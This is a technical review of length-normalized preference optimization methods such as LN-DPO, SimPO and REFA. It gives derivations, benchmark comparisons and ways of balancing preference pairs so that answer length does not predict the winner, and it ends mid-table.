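DPO's loss comes from an objective that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. To see what LN-DPO optimizes, one can run the same derivation backwards. Its reward has the form

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels in the margin. Solving for the policy gives

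$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{|y|\,(r(x,y) - c(x))/\beta}$$

The baseline $c(x)$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy is the solution to a different problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|y|\,\big(r(x,y) - c(x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL penalty remains, but the policy now maximizes the reward that explains the annotators' choices after a baseline is subtracted and the difference is multiplied by length. If two answers are equally good, the longer one therefore gains more probability when their reward is above the baseline and loses more when it is below.

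A policy can therefore have a zero margin and still favor one length much more than the reference model does. In the running example, the policy's odds of writing the long answer rather than the short one are 22,000 times the reference model's. If annotators chose each answer equally often, DPO would move the odds back to the reference model's, while LN-DPO would leave them unchanged. With log-ratios of −0.05, LN-DPO would also leave an equally large shift toward the *short* answer unchanged. Log-ratios are often negative later in training, which may be one reason LN-DPO tends to shorten answers.

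### Comparisons with plain DPO

Meng and colleagues tested LN-DPO in two of their four setups, with opposite results. On Mistral-Base, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 21.0%, close to SimPO's 21.5%, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 10.4% to 15.2%. On Mistral-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate fell from 26.8% to 21.7%, and the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 16.3% to 15.6%.

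They attribute this to a strong length bias in the preference data for Mistral-Base but not for Mistral-Instruct. Normalization would then help only when there is a length bias to remove, since DPO's reference model already supplies a margin for each pair. This explains the lack of a benefit on Mistral-Instruct better than it explains the five-point loss. If the two answers in every pair were equally long, LN-DPO would be equivalent to DPO with a beta that varied with the answers' length, so an unsuitable beta may have caused part of the loss.

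Two other experiments do not fit the explanation well. One is the averaged variant that Lu and colleagues tested alongside SamPO, which multiplies the LN-DPO margin by the pair's mean length. The result is exactly the part of the DPO margin that comes from the difference per token, so beta can stay on DPO's usual scale. Lu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the pairs for Mistral-Base, yet averaging shortened the answers without raising the length-controlled win rate. (The method called "Length-normed DPO" in their results is R-DPO.)

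Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that normalization helped when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers, as Meng and colleagues had done with Mistral-Instruct. After three epochs, it had raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% and shortened the average answer from 2,169 to 1,942 characters. The raw win rate hardly changed.

| Model | Answers in the training pairs | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, normalized | Change in length | Source |
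|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | UltraFeedback's | 15.1% | 21.0% | – | Meng and colleagues |
| Mistral-Instruct | Model's own | 26.8% | 21.7% | – | Meng and colleagues |
| Tulu2-13B (rescaled) | UltraFeedback's | 15.0% | 14.5% | −24% | Lu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Model's own | 41.9% | 44.3% | −10% | Zhao and colleagues |

Dividing by length thus shortens answers more consistently than it improves them. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* reports results for three more models on the first version of AlpacaEval, which does not control for length. LN-DPO scored 0.4 to 1.6 points below DPO on all three. The judge may have preferred DPO's answers because they were longer, so these scores are only weak evidence that LN-DPO's answers were worse.

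### Normalization among other changes to DPO

To find out which of the many proposed changes to DPO help, Zhao and colleagues added each one separately to DPO and then to LN-DPO. The table shows the average change in percentage points across four AlpacaEval 2 win rates, raw and length-controlled, with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B as judges.

| Change | Added to DPO | Added to LN-DPO |
|---|---|---|
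| Length normalization | +1.76 | – |
| Scaling each margin by the reference model's certainty | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling to select the training answers | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Mixed reference model | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Constant target margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −1.21 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning term | – | −2.26 |

Length normalization was the only change that clearly improved plain DPO. The mixed reference model became useful only in combination with it. This mixture replaces part of the reference model's contribution to the margin with SimPO's constant:

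$$m_{\text{mix}} = \beta\big[\bar\ell(y_w)-\bar\ell(y_l)\big] - \alpha\beta\big[\bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)-\bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big] - (1-\alpha)\gamma$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives LN-DPO, and $\alpha = 0$ gives SimPO. Zhao and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.25$, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 44.3% to 47.5%, so giving the reference model less weight worked better than giving it full weight.

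The final method, RainbowPO, combines normalization, the mixed reference model and the scaling by certainty, and it reached 51.7%. Removing normalization lowered this to 45.7% and lengthened the average answer from 1,878 to 2,108 characters. Removing either of the other two components lowered the score by one to three points.

However, careful tuning narrows the gap between DPO and LN-DPO. In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO further and reached a length-controlled rate of 43.7%, only 0.6 points below LN-DPO, though the tuned DPO model's answers were still about 18% longer. SimPO, also tuned, reached 48.4%.

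### Sensitivity to training settings

Ahrabian and colleagues ran a grid search for each of DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO, whereas most papers compare a new method at its best settings with a baseline at default ones. The search varied beta, the learning rate and the number of epochs, as well as SimPO's target margin. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a dataset about safety and helpfulness and tested it on prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They cut off answers at 256 tokens and scored them with a reward model. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours.

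At their best settings, the three methods scored similarly but differed in length:

| Measure | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the fine-tuned model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| Win rate against the fine-tuned model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Win rate against the dataset's chosen answers | 77.1% | 77.7% | 79.5% |

In a direct comparison, LN-DPO beat DPO on 49.5% of prompts and lost on 49.0%. Its answers were about 16% shorter, with no measurable loss of quality according to this reward model.

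The KL divergence appears to be a sum over each answer's tokens, so shorter answers would lower it automatically. Dividing it by the average answer length leaves LN-DPO's divergence about 12% below DPO's and puts SimPO's about 3% above DPO's. This fits Ahrabian and colleagues' view that LN-DPO is preferable when a model must stay close to its starting point, for example to preserve its other abilities.

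The methods differed more when the settings were not ideal. DPO's performance dropped sharply between its best run and the run at the 75th percentile, while LN-DPO's and SimPO's dropped less. Lowering beta improved DPO's average results but made them more variable. LN-DPO's results varied relatively little, so a developer who can do only a few runs has a better chance of a good result with it.

The effect on length was less robust, since LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO among the best quarter of runs. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend trying SimPO first, and LN-DPO ranked second in most of their experiments. They tested one model and one training dataset, so the ranking may not hold for other models or datasets.

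### Use in released models

The Tulu 3 team chose LN-DPO after comparing four methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early fine-tuned checkpoint that averaged 55.7 across benchmarks:

| Method | Settings tried | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 55.5 |
| LN-DPO | 6 | 57.3 |

Only LN-DPO improved on the starting model, but the comparison favors it because its result is the best of six runs, while the team ran plain DPO once. That DPO run lasted three epochs, and LN-DPO runs with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs scored between 46.8 and 55.7. The best LN-DPO run lasted one epoch, which the team did not try with plain DPO, so the shorter training may explain as much of the gain as the normalization does.

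The team trained the final 8- and 70-billion-parameter models with LN-DPO for one epoch, using a beta of 5, on about 271,000 and 334,000 preference pairs respectively. In a later comparison on the same prompts, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one. The team also computed the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, so that it did not have to stay in memory. This removes much of SimPO's memory advantage.

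Later work also uses a beta of 5. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes length-normalized DPO as the OLMo setting and uses it with this beta to train OLMo 2 7B on that model's official preference data. *Limite 1B* (November 2026) uses the same beta for a small mathematics model. Its DPO stage was short, with 140 updates of 128 pairs each, drawn from the mathematics part of a preference dataset made for Olmo 3. The 65,536-token context window fit every pair without truncation. Unnormalized margins can become extreme for answers this long.

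Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a broader family of losses that includes LN-DPO. Some members also contain a term based on each answer's own normalized reward:

$$\delta = \sigma\big(\beta\,a(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\,a(y_l)\big)$$

Like DPO's loss, LN-DPO's loss can be low even when both answers have lost probability. In $\delta$, the gradient for each answer depends on that answer's own reward, so training can keep raising the chosen answer's probability even when it has a large lead over the rejected one.

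*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trains Qwen3.5-4B with a relatively small beta of 0.5 and an additional supervised fine-tuning term. Some of its preference pairs are tool calls of only about 7.5 words, for which a normalized beta of 0.5 roughly equals an ordinary DPO beta of 0.05. Another 447 pairs teach style, and the study normalizes by length because the model could otherwise learn to tell the preferred answer from the rejected one by length alone.

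## How length normalization can go wrong

Length normalization makes the reward depend on an average per token, but that average also tends to change with length.

### Cutting off rejected answers

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that length normalization lets the loss fall without teaching the model anything about quality. Later tokens are usually easier to predict, so ending a rejected answer early would lower its average log-probability and therefore the loss.

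Their premise is a conjecture about the average log-probability per token, $\bar\ell(y)$. For some non-empty set of coherent answers, uncertainty falls as the answer grows:

$$\frac{\partial\,\big(-\bar\ell(y)\big)}{\partial\,|y|} < 0$$

As evidence, they plot this uncertainty against length for answers in UltraFeedback, and it falls with length for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The plot compares different answers, so part of the trend may come from the kinds of text that tend to be long. Gupta and colleagues accept that the conjecture may fail for incoherent text or unfamiliar domains.

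Suppose a rejected answer has 400 tokens, with an average log-probability of −1.1 over the first 200 and −0.7 over the last 200. The overall average is −0.9, so with a beta of 2, SimPO's reward for the answer is −1.8. Removing the last 200 tokens lowers the reward to −2.2. If the chosen answer also has a reward of −1.8, the margin rises from 0 to 0.4, and the loss without a target margin falls from 0.69 to 0.51. With a plain sum, the same cut would increase the loss, because the rejected answer's log-probability would rise from −360 to −220.

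The proof that training exploits this shortcut has a gap. It differentiates the loss with respect to the length of the rejected answer, but that length is fixed in the data, and training can only change the probabilities of the answer's tokens. One of them is the end-of-sequence token, and the loss makes that token *less* likely at the end of a rejected answer. Generating new answers between rounds doesn't close the gap, because the gradient doesn't pass through the sampling.

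A weaker version of the argument holds, because SimPO gives somewhat more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won. For example, two equally good answers might have 400 and 200 tokens, with average log-probabilities of −0.9 and −1.1 per token. Without a target margin, SimPO gives the pair a weight of 0.40 if the longer answer won and 0.60 if the shorter one did. With a target margin of 1.6, the weights are 0.77 and 0.88. LN-DPO, which Gupta and colleagues also list as vulnerable, starts with equal weights because its reference model also gives the longer answer the higher average. The effect in SimPO cannot be very strong, since its answers were longer than DPO's in most of the original experiments.

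### Controlling the end-of-sequence token

REFA's remedy is a penalty on the probability of stopping:

$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda \sum_{y} P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)\,\max\big(0,\; L_{\max} - |y|\big)$$

The sum covers all answers to a prompt, and $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest. The further an answer falls short of $L_{\max}$, the more the penalty discourages the model from ending it at that point. The rest of the loss compares a set of good answers with a set of bad ones. With one answer in each set, it reduces to SimPO with a target margin of $\log \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is REFA's weight on the bad answers.

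The penalty also applies to good answers, and it can cancel the training signal that teaches the model to stop at the end of a good short answer. For Mistral-Base, $\lambda$ was only 0.00005. Suppose a chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 400. If the model is nearly certain to stop at the end of the chosen answer, the penalty pushes the log-probability of stopping down with a strength of 0.00005 × 200 = 0.01. With REFA's $\beta$ of 3 and $\gamma$ of 2, and equal scores for the two answers, the preference term pushes it up with a strength of 3 × ⅔ ÷ 200, which is also 0.01.

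On AlpacaEval 2, REFA mostly beat the published SimPO scores:

| Model | Length-controlled, SimPO | Length-controlled, REFA | Raw, SimPO | Raw, REFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 21.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3-Base | 22.0% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 23.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1% | 32.5% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 44.7% | 49.7% | 40.5% | 50.7% |

REFA's gains may not come from the penalty. REFA trained on several answers per prompt, and for the Instruct models a newer reward model ranked them. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model, SimPO reached 53.7% on Llama-3-Instruct. In a test on Mistral-Base that varied only $\lambda$, answers grew longer as $\lambda$ increased, and a moderate value gave the best win rates. This shows that the penalty controls length, but not that the models had been using the shortcut.

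Llama-3-Instruct's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.4% to 52.2% over three rounds of training on its own answers, while its raw win rate rose from 38.7% to 60.3%. The gap widened from about 1 point to 8, which suggests that the answers were also getting longer.

Gupta and colleagues use the same token to shorten answers or to hit a target length. One variant raises the probability of stopping where the training answers stop. Another penalizes stopping before a budget of 128 to 512 tokens and rewards stopping after it. As $\lambda$ grows, the average length approaches the budget, but enforcing the budget too strictly lowers the win rate.

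### SimPO's collapse to very short answers

Lu and colleagues saw an actual collapse when they ran SimPO on Pythia 2.8B. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 256 prompts with those of the fine-tuned starting model:

| Method | Tokens, dialogues | Win rate, dialogues | Tokens, summaries | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 250.07 | 74.49% | 53.80 | 60.98% |
| SamPO | 112.95 | 82.80% | 69.52 | 65.71% |
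| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 41.29 | 86.12% | 41.43 | 45.68% |
| SimPO | 14.77 | 78.91% | 31.90 | 33.33% |

In one dialogue, the preferred answer in the data offered to provide links, while SimPO's answer was just "Sure!" Some of SimPO's summaries lacked a subject or were ungrammatical. Its summaries were only about 16% shorter than the preferred ones, so their low win rate probably has more to do with quality than length.

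The high win rate on dialogues is harder to explain. Lu and colleagues suspect that a forced choice between two answers led GPT-4 to favor oversimplified ones. The method with the highest win rate also produced short answers, which evidently did well in this comparison. DPO may have been at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 250 tokens, just below the cap of 256, so the cap must have cut off most of them. The dialogues are also an unreliable test. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) could not get DPO to beat the fine-tuned model on them, and their results varied widely between runs.

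The learning rate probably explains much of the collapse. Lu and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for Pythia, with a beta of 2.5 and one epoch. They chose this large beta because SimPO had collapsed with a beta of 0.1 and three epochs. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B on the same summaries. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which suits DPO, SimPO over-optimized with every target margin they tried, but it performed much better at $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

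The larger models that Lu and colleagues trained with SimPO did not collapse to responses of a few words. Tulu2-13B, trained at the same high learning rate as Pythia, averaged 336 tokens per response on AlpacaEval 2, but its length-controlled win rate fell from 10.0% to 7.8%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained at $4 \times 10^{-7}$, averaged 375 tokens, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 31.3%. The two runs also differed in target margin, so the learning rate may not be the only cause of the different results.

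*ECHO* (2026), a study of how preference training makes a model's vocabulary collapse, links degenerate text to training time and the starting model as well. SimPO produced degenerate text in 0.7% of outputs after a normal amount of training and 28% after three times as much. The longer run reached 80% when training updated all of the model's parameters. The study traces such failures to a shift in the model's internal state that favors the same tokens regardless of context. SimPO raised some tokens by about 18 nats, a factor of 66 million, when training started from base models. When it started from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B checkpoint used in the original SimPO work, no token rose by more than 4.3 nats, a factor of about 74. A small model like Pythia with one epoch of fine-tuning may be closer to the riskier base-model case.

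None of this explains why the dialogue answers became *short*, but normalization may be part of the reason. The average answer in these dialogues is about 80 tokens long, so each token of a 5-token answer gets about 16 times the weight of a token in an average one. Most of that extra weight cancels if short answers win as often as they lose. Some of it remains if short winners get larger weights than long ones, as the conjecture implies, and a high learning rate would amplify the difference. Nobody seems to have tested this.

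### What the missing reference model adds

A language model's probabilities always sum to 1, but the share that goes to the answers in the data can change. The DPO and SimPO losses depend only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so neither holds that share fixed. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants in the DPO loss, so they affect how much weight a pair gets but do not move the policy back toward the reference model.

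DPO rewards only improvement over the starting model, which limits how much change its loss requires. SimPO has no such baseline, so its loss requires a large change if the chosen answer starts out much less predictable than the rejected one.

Çağatan and Akgün relate SimPO to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. The bonus increases as the policy's own text becomes less probable, so unlike a KL penalty, it does not keep the policy from drifting. In their reinforcement learning runs on the Reddit summaries, models with the bonus over-optimized at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, whatever the size of the bonus, while models with a KL penalty remained stable.

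This is only indirect evidence about SimPO, which trains on fixed pairs and never samples from the policy. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimization in that setting. In *ECHO*, a loss that ranked answers per token produced degenerate text in 99% of outputs both with and without a reference model, which supports the conclusion that a reference model is not sufficient. In *SimPER* (2025), which presents a related loss without hyperparameters, adding a reference model usually lowered benchmark scores, as did removing length normalization.

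### A penalty for changes in total probability

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, presented at ICML 2026, attributes over-optimization to this missing constraint. Its example again has three answers, of which training compares only two. If both lose probability, the unseen third gains it. The proposed remedy is to add a penalty to LN-DPO or SimPO:

$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

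The penalty is zero when the sum of the two normalized probabilities matches the reference model's. If both answers lose 0.5 per token in log-probability, the penalty is 0.25$\lambda$. The preference term pushes the two answers in opposite directions, so even a weak penalty can counteract a drift they share. However, adding the penalty to SimPO requires the reference model that SimPO was designed to avoid.

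The penalty preserves the typical predictability of the answers' tokens, not the pair's total probability, because a normalized probability is not the probability of an answer. In the running example, if both answers start at an average of −1.0 per token, and the 400-token answer rises to −0.9 while the 200-token one falls to −1.11, the penalty stays at zero. But the short answer, which accounts for almost all of the pair's actual probability, becomes about 4 billion times less likely. The three-answer example also doesn't scale up well, because two answers with probabilities of $e^{-400}$ and $e^{-200}$ have practically no probability to lose to a third.

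| Model | DPO | LN-DPO with penalty | SimPO | SimPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 25.5% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0% | 9.9% | 5.2% | 8.7% |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The penalty helped SimPO only on OLMo, where plain SimPO had barely improved on the starting model's 4.5%. For DPO, the table does not separate the effects of normalization and the penalty. A separate ablation finds that adding the penalty to LN-DPO gains 0.7 to 1.9 points. But the ablation's scores for the penalized models differ from those in the table by 1.9 to 4.4 points, so the gains are hard to trust.

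The evidence that the penalty keeps chosen answers from losing probability is also mixed. On Llama, the chosen answers kept roughly their original likelihood. On Mistral, the average log-ratio per token was −0.48 with LN-DPO and the penalty, compared with −0.30 under plain DPO, and OLMo showed a similar change. The penalized runs used learning rates about three times as high, which may explain both the larger drift and some of the improvement in win rate.

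### Malladi's argument for normalization

Another line of work tries to justify normalization from the way models label preference data. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, assumes that the annotating model's reward grows in proportion to length:

$$r_{\mathrm{LM}}(x,y) = |y|\, r^*(x,y)$$

Here $r^*$ is the reward without the length bias. Malladi sets $r^*$ equal to the policy's average log-probability per token and trains the policy to rank the chosen answer higher by this measure. The resulting loss is SimPO's with no target margin and a beta of 1.

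The argument doesn't go through. The labels come from the biased reward, so if they follow the Bradley-Terry model, the normalized loss is lowest when

$$\bar\ell(y_1) - \bar\ell(y_2) = |y_1|\,r^*(x,y_1) - |y_2|\,r^*(x,y_2)$$

The policy's average log-probability then reproduces the annotator's length bias instead of removing it. To recover $r^*$, the loss would have to multiply the policy's score by length before predicting the annotator's choice, for the same reason that R-DPO's length term has a plus sign. Multiplying the average log-probability by length gives the sum of the token log-probabilities, so Malladi's assumptions lead to the loss without normalization.

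The signs also conflict, because a log-probability is never positive. If $r^*$ is an average log-probability, $|y|\,r^*$ normally falls with length. With an average of −1 for both answers, the annotator's rewards would be −400 and −200, and the shorter answer would almost always win. Malladi presents the derivation as hand-wavy intuition and admits to working backwards from the desired loss. The broader suggestion that developers can adjust the loss for known biases in the annotator is sound, and R-DPO and BA-DPO do this.

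The "infinity" in the title refers to a gap in the derivation of DPO. Malladi points out that the partition function $Z(x)$ may not exist if answers can be arbitrarily long. It does exist when the reward is bounded, because the reference model's probabilities sum to at most 1, but it may not when the reward grows with length. For example, if the reference model stops with probability 1/200 at each token and beta is 0.1, a reward that rises by more than about 0.0005 per token makes $Z(x)$ infinite, and no optimal policy exists.

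The problem is worse without a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün's entropy-based derivation of SimPO sums $e^{r/\alpha}$ over all answers, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so the sum is infinite even when the reward is bounded. A length cap makes the sum finite, but the optimal policy then puts nearly all of its probability on answers close to the cap. Çağatan and Akgün add length normalization afterwards as a practical fix, so their derivation does not justify it either.

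### Smaller updates for tokens in long answers

Normalization also hurts when the extra length carries content. In SimPO and LN-DPO, each token's weight in the update is proportional to $1/|y|$. Suppose an answer loses because of a 20-token mistake. The mistake makes up 10% of the tokens that training pushes down in a 200-token answer, but only 1% in a 2,000-token answer. Each token of the mistake in the longer answer also gets a tenth of the weight it would get in the shorter one. Plain DPO would give these tokens the same weight in both answers if the margins were equal.

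The smaller share slows learning but does not necessarily change the final result. A pair keeps a large weight until its averages are far enough apart, so long answers can catch up with enough training. But preference training usually lasts only one to three epochs. Equal weight per answer also prevents pairs with very long answers from dominating the updates.

Answers that begin with the same words reveal a less obvious effect. Suppose the 400-token and 200-token answers share their first 100 tokens. In DPO, the upward and downward pushes on this opening cancel exactly. With normalization, the net push in units of the pair's weight is

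$$\frac{100}{400} - \frac{100}{200} = -0.25$$

if the longer answer won, and +0.25 if the shorter one did. Training on a longer winner therefore makes the shared opening less likely, even when it is correct. Two solutions to the same problem often start with the same steps, so this could matter for reasoning tasks.

None of these studies isolates how much smaller updates hurt performance. Smaller updates may have contributed to the five-point drop that Meng and colleagues found when they normalized DPO on Mistral-Instruct. SimPO has also lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks in some runs, but a learning rate that is too high could have the same effect.

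## Choosing preference pairs so that length does not predict the winner

The corrections described so far mostly change the loss and keep the preference pairs fixed. Developers can also change the pairs so that longer answers win as often as they lose, with a similar difference in token count in both cases. As explained earlier, the first updates then do not favor length itself on balance.

### How length gets into the pairs

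In most preference datasets, the longer answer wins somewhat more often than it loses. Singhal and colleagues found that it won 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of comparisons in three datasets. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that the shorter answer won 40% of the time in a pool of 155,000 human preference pairs. The longer answer is not always better. In the medical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers were systematically longer, but answers that did well tended to score worse on safety.

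Models that label preference pairs have their own length biases. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes building pairs without a judge by using a larger model's answer as the chosen one and a smaller model's answer as the rejected one. When GPT-4o relabeled the same answers, the model trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer on AlpacaEval 2 than the model trained on labels based on model size.

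Reward models can also be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one. The correct answers averaged 171 words, or 477 after padding. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, picked it less often when it was padded.

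Even when the procedure for choosing pairs is the same, whether the chosen answers are shorter or longer than the rejected ones can depend on the model that writes them. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), the chosen answers were generally shorter for Phi-3 and longer for Llama 3.

Filtering preference pairs for other reasons can also change how often the shorter answer wins. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* compares methods meant to keep the most useful training examples. When each method kept a tenth of the human pairs, the shorter answer had won in 45% of the pairs kept by TRAK and 81% of those kept by TracIn. A developer who balances a dataset for length before such filtering should therefore check the balance again afterwards.

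### Pairs written by a strong and a weak model

If the same two models write every pair, any difference in their habits helps to predict the winner. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci and colleagues express this as a formula. Suppose the chosen answers have some feature with probability $p_c$ and the rejected answers with probability $p_r$. Someone who sees only this feature can then guess the winner with accuracy

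$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose each pair contains one answer from a larger model and one from a smaller model, and 80% of the larger model's answers exceed 300 words but only 30% of the smaller model's do. Guessing that an answer came from the larger model if it exceeds 300 words, and from the smaller model otherwise, is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not make length less predictive.

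To test the consequences, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an existing preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models had written the answers and a judge had ranked them. They generated new answers with five pairs of models and always labeled the larger model's answer as chosen. The table shows how often the chosen answer was longer and the change in average benchmark scores after training on each dataset. The fourth column averages this change over four trained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and the last column gives it for OLMo 2 1B on fewer benchmarks.

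| Source of chosen and rejected answers | Chosen answer longer | Median lead, characters | Change in points, four models | Change in points, OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 87% | 723 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | 48% | 0 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
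| OLMo 2 32B and 1B | 44% | −8 | +1.0 | −0.4 |

No single pair of generators came close to matching the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs also fell well short, even though length hardly predicted the winner in them. Length therefore cannot explain most of the shortfall. The training used LN-DPO, which reduces the influence of length, so length might have mattered more under plain DPO.

The chosen and rejected answers differed in formatting even where they did not differ in length. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on eleven features of answers to mathematics problems, such as bold text and the marker before the final result. It scored a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for an OLMo 2 pair of generators and 100% of the time for another pair. During DPO, the implicit reward also ranked the training pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often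 when the data came from a single pair of generators than with the original data, but benchmark scores improved less. This suggests that the models were learning to recognize which generator wrote an answer. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so they have not shown that formatting caused the poor results.

Using more generators helps somewhat. With nine models and no judge, the average gain of the four trained models rose from 0.4 points to 1.0. But if stronger models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the winner no matter how many models contribute.

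### Dropping and matching pairs

Suppose the longer answer wins 70 of 100 preference pairs. In 40 of the pairs, the lengths differ by 50 tokens and the longer answer wins 22. In the other 60, they differ by 300 tokens and the longer answer wins 48. Across all 100 pairs, the correlation between being the longer answer and winning is 0.4. A developer could drop the 60 pairs with the large gap, which lowers the correlation to 0.1, or discard longer winners at random until they are as numerous as shorter winners, which lowers it to 0.

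| Selection | Pairs left | Longer answer wins | Correlation | Average lead of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70% | 0.40 | 110 tokens |
| Drop gaps above 100 tokens | 40 | 55% | 0.10 | 5 tokens |
| Match numbers overall | 60 | 50% | 0 | 36 tokens |
| Match numbers for each gap size | 60 | 50% | 0 | 0 tokens |
| Drop large gaps, then match | 36 | 50% | 0 | 0 tokens |

Keeping equal numbers of pairs with longer and shorter winners removes the correlation between being longer and winning. But in the remaining pairs, the longer winners exceed their losers by more tokens than the shorter winners fall short of theirs. Plain DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so it would still raise the probability of more tokens than it lowers. Matching pairs with similar length gaps solves this without discarding more pairs here.

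The share of pairs that matching discards rises quickly with the imbalance. Matching would keep at most 37% of the Qwen3 4B pairs above and 26% of the Gemma 2 pairs. Weighting wastes less data. If each of the 70 longer winners counts 3/7 as much as a shorter winner, the two groups have equal total weight, and the data are statistically worth about 84 equally weighted pairs, compared with the 60 that matching would keep.

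A dataset can also be balanced overall but unbalanced within each type of prompt. If the longer answer wins 80% of the chat pairs and 20% of an equal number of mathematics pairs, it wins half of all pairs, but a model can still learn to write long chat answers and short solutions. Curci and colleagues make the same point about spurious features in general. It is therefore safer to match on length within each type of prompt.

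*Olmo 3* describes a filter of the first kind. Some of the preference data for its Instruct models came from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, and some came from a larger set of models with a GPT judge. In each source, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in at least a fifth of the unfiltered pairs. The Olmo team removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. The filter discards comparisons in which one answer covers far more than the other, regardless of which won. The team did not apply the limit to the other data, noting that longer answers help with reasoning tasks.

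*Olmo 3* reports that the performance drop mentioned earlier appeared particularly on mathematics benchmarks, but that the team almost always preferred the model with shorter answers in informal tests. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model that had started from the filtered data was better than the one that had not. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team suspects that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during reinforcement learning.

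Singhal and colleagues tested matching in RLHF. They grouped pairs by length difference in steps of 10 tokens and discarded longer winners until each group was balanced, then trained reward models on the result:

| Dataset | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, matched pairs | Correlation of reward with length, all pairs | Correlation, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
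| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

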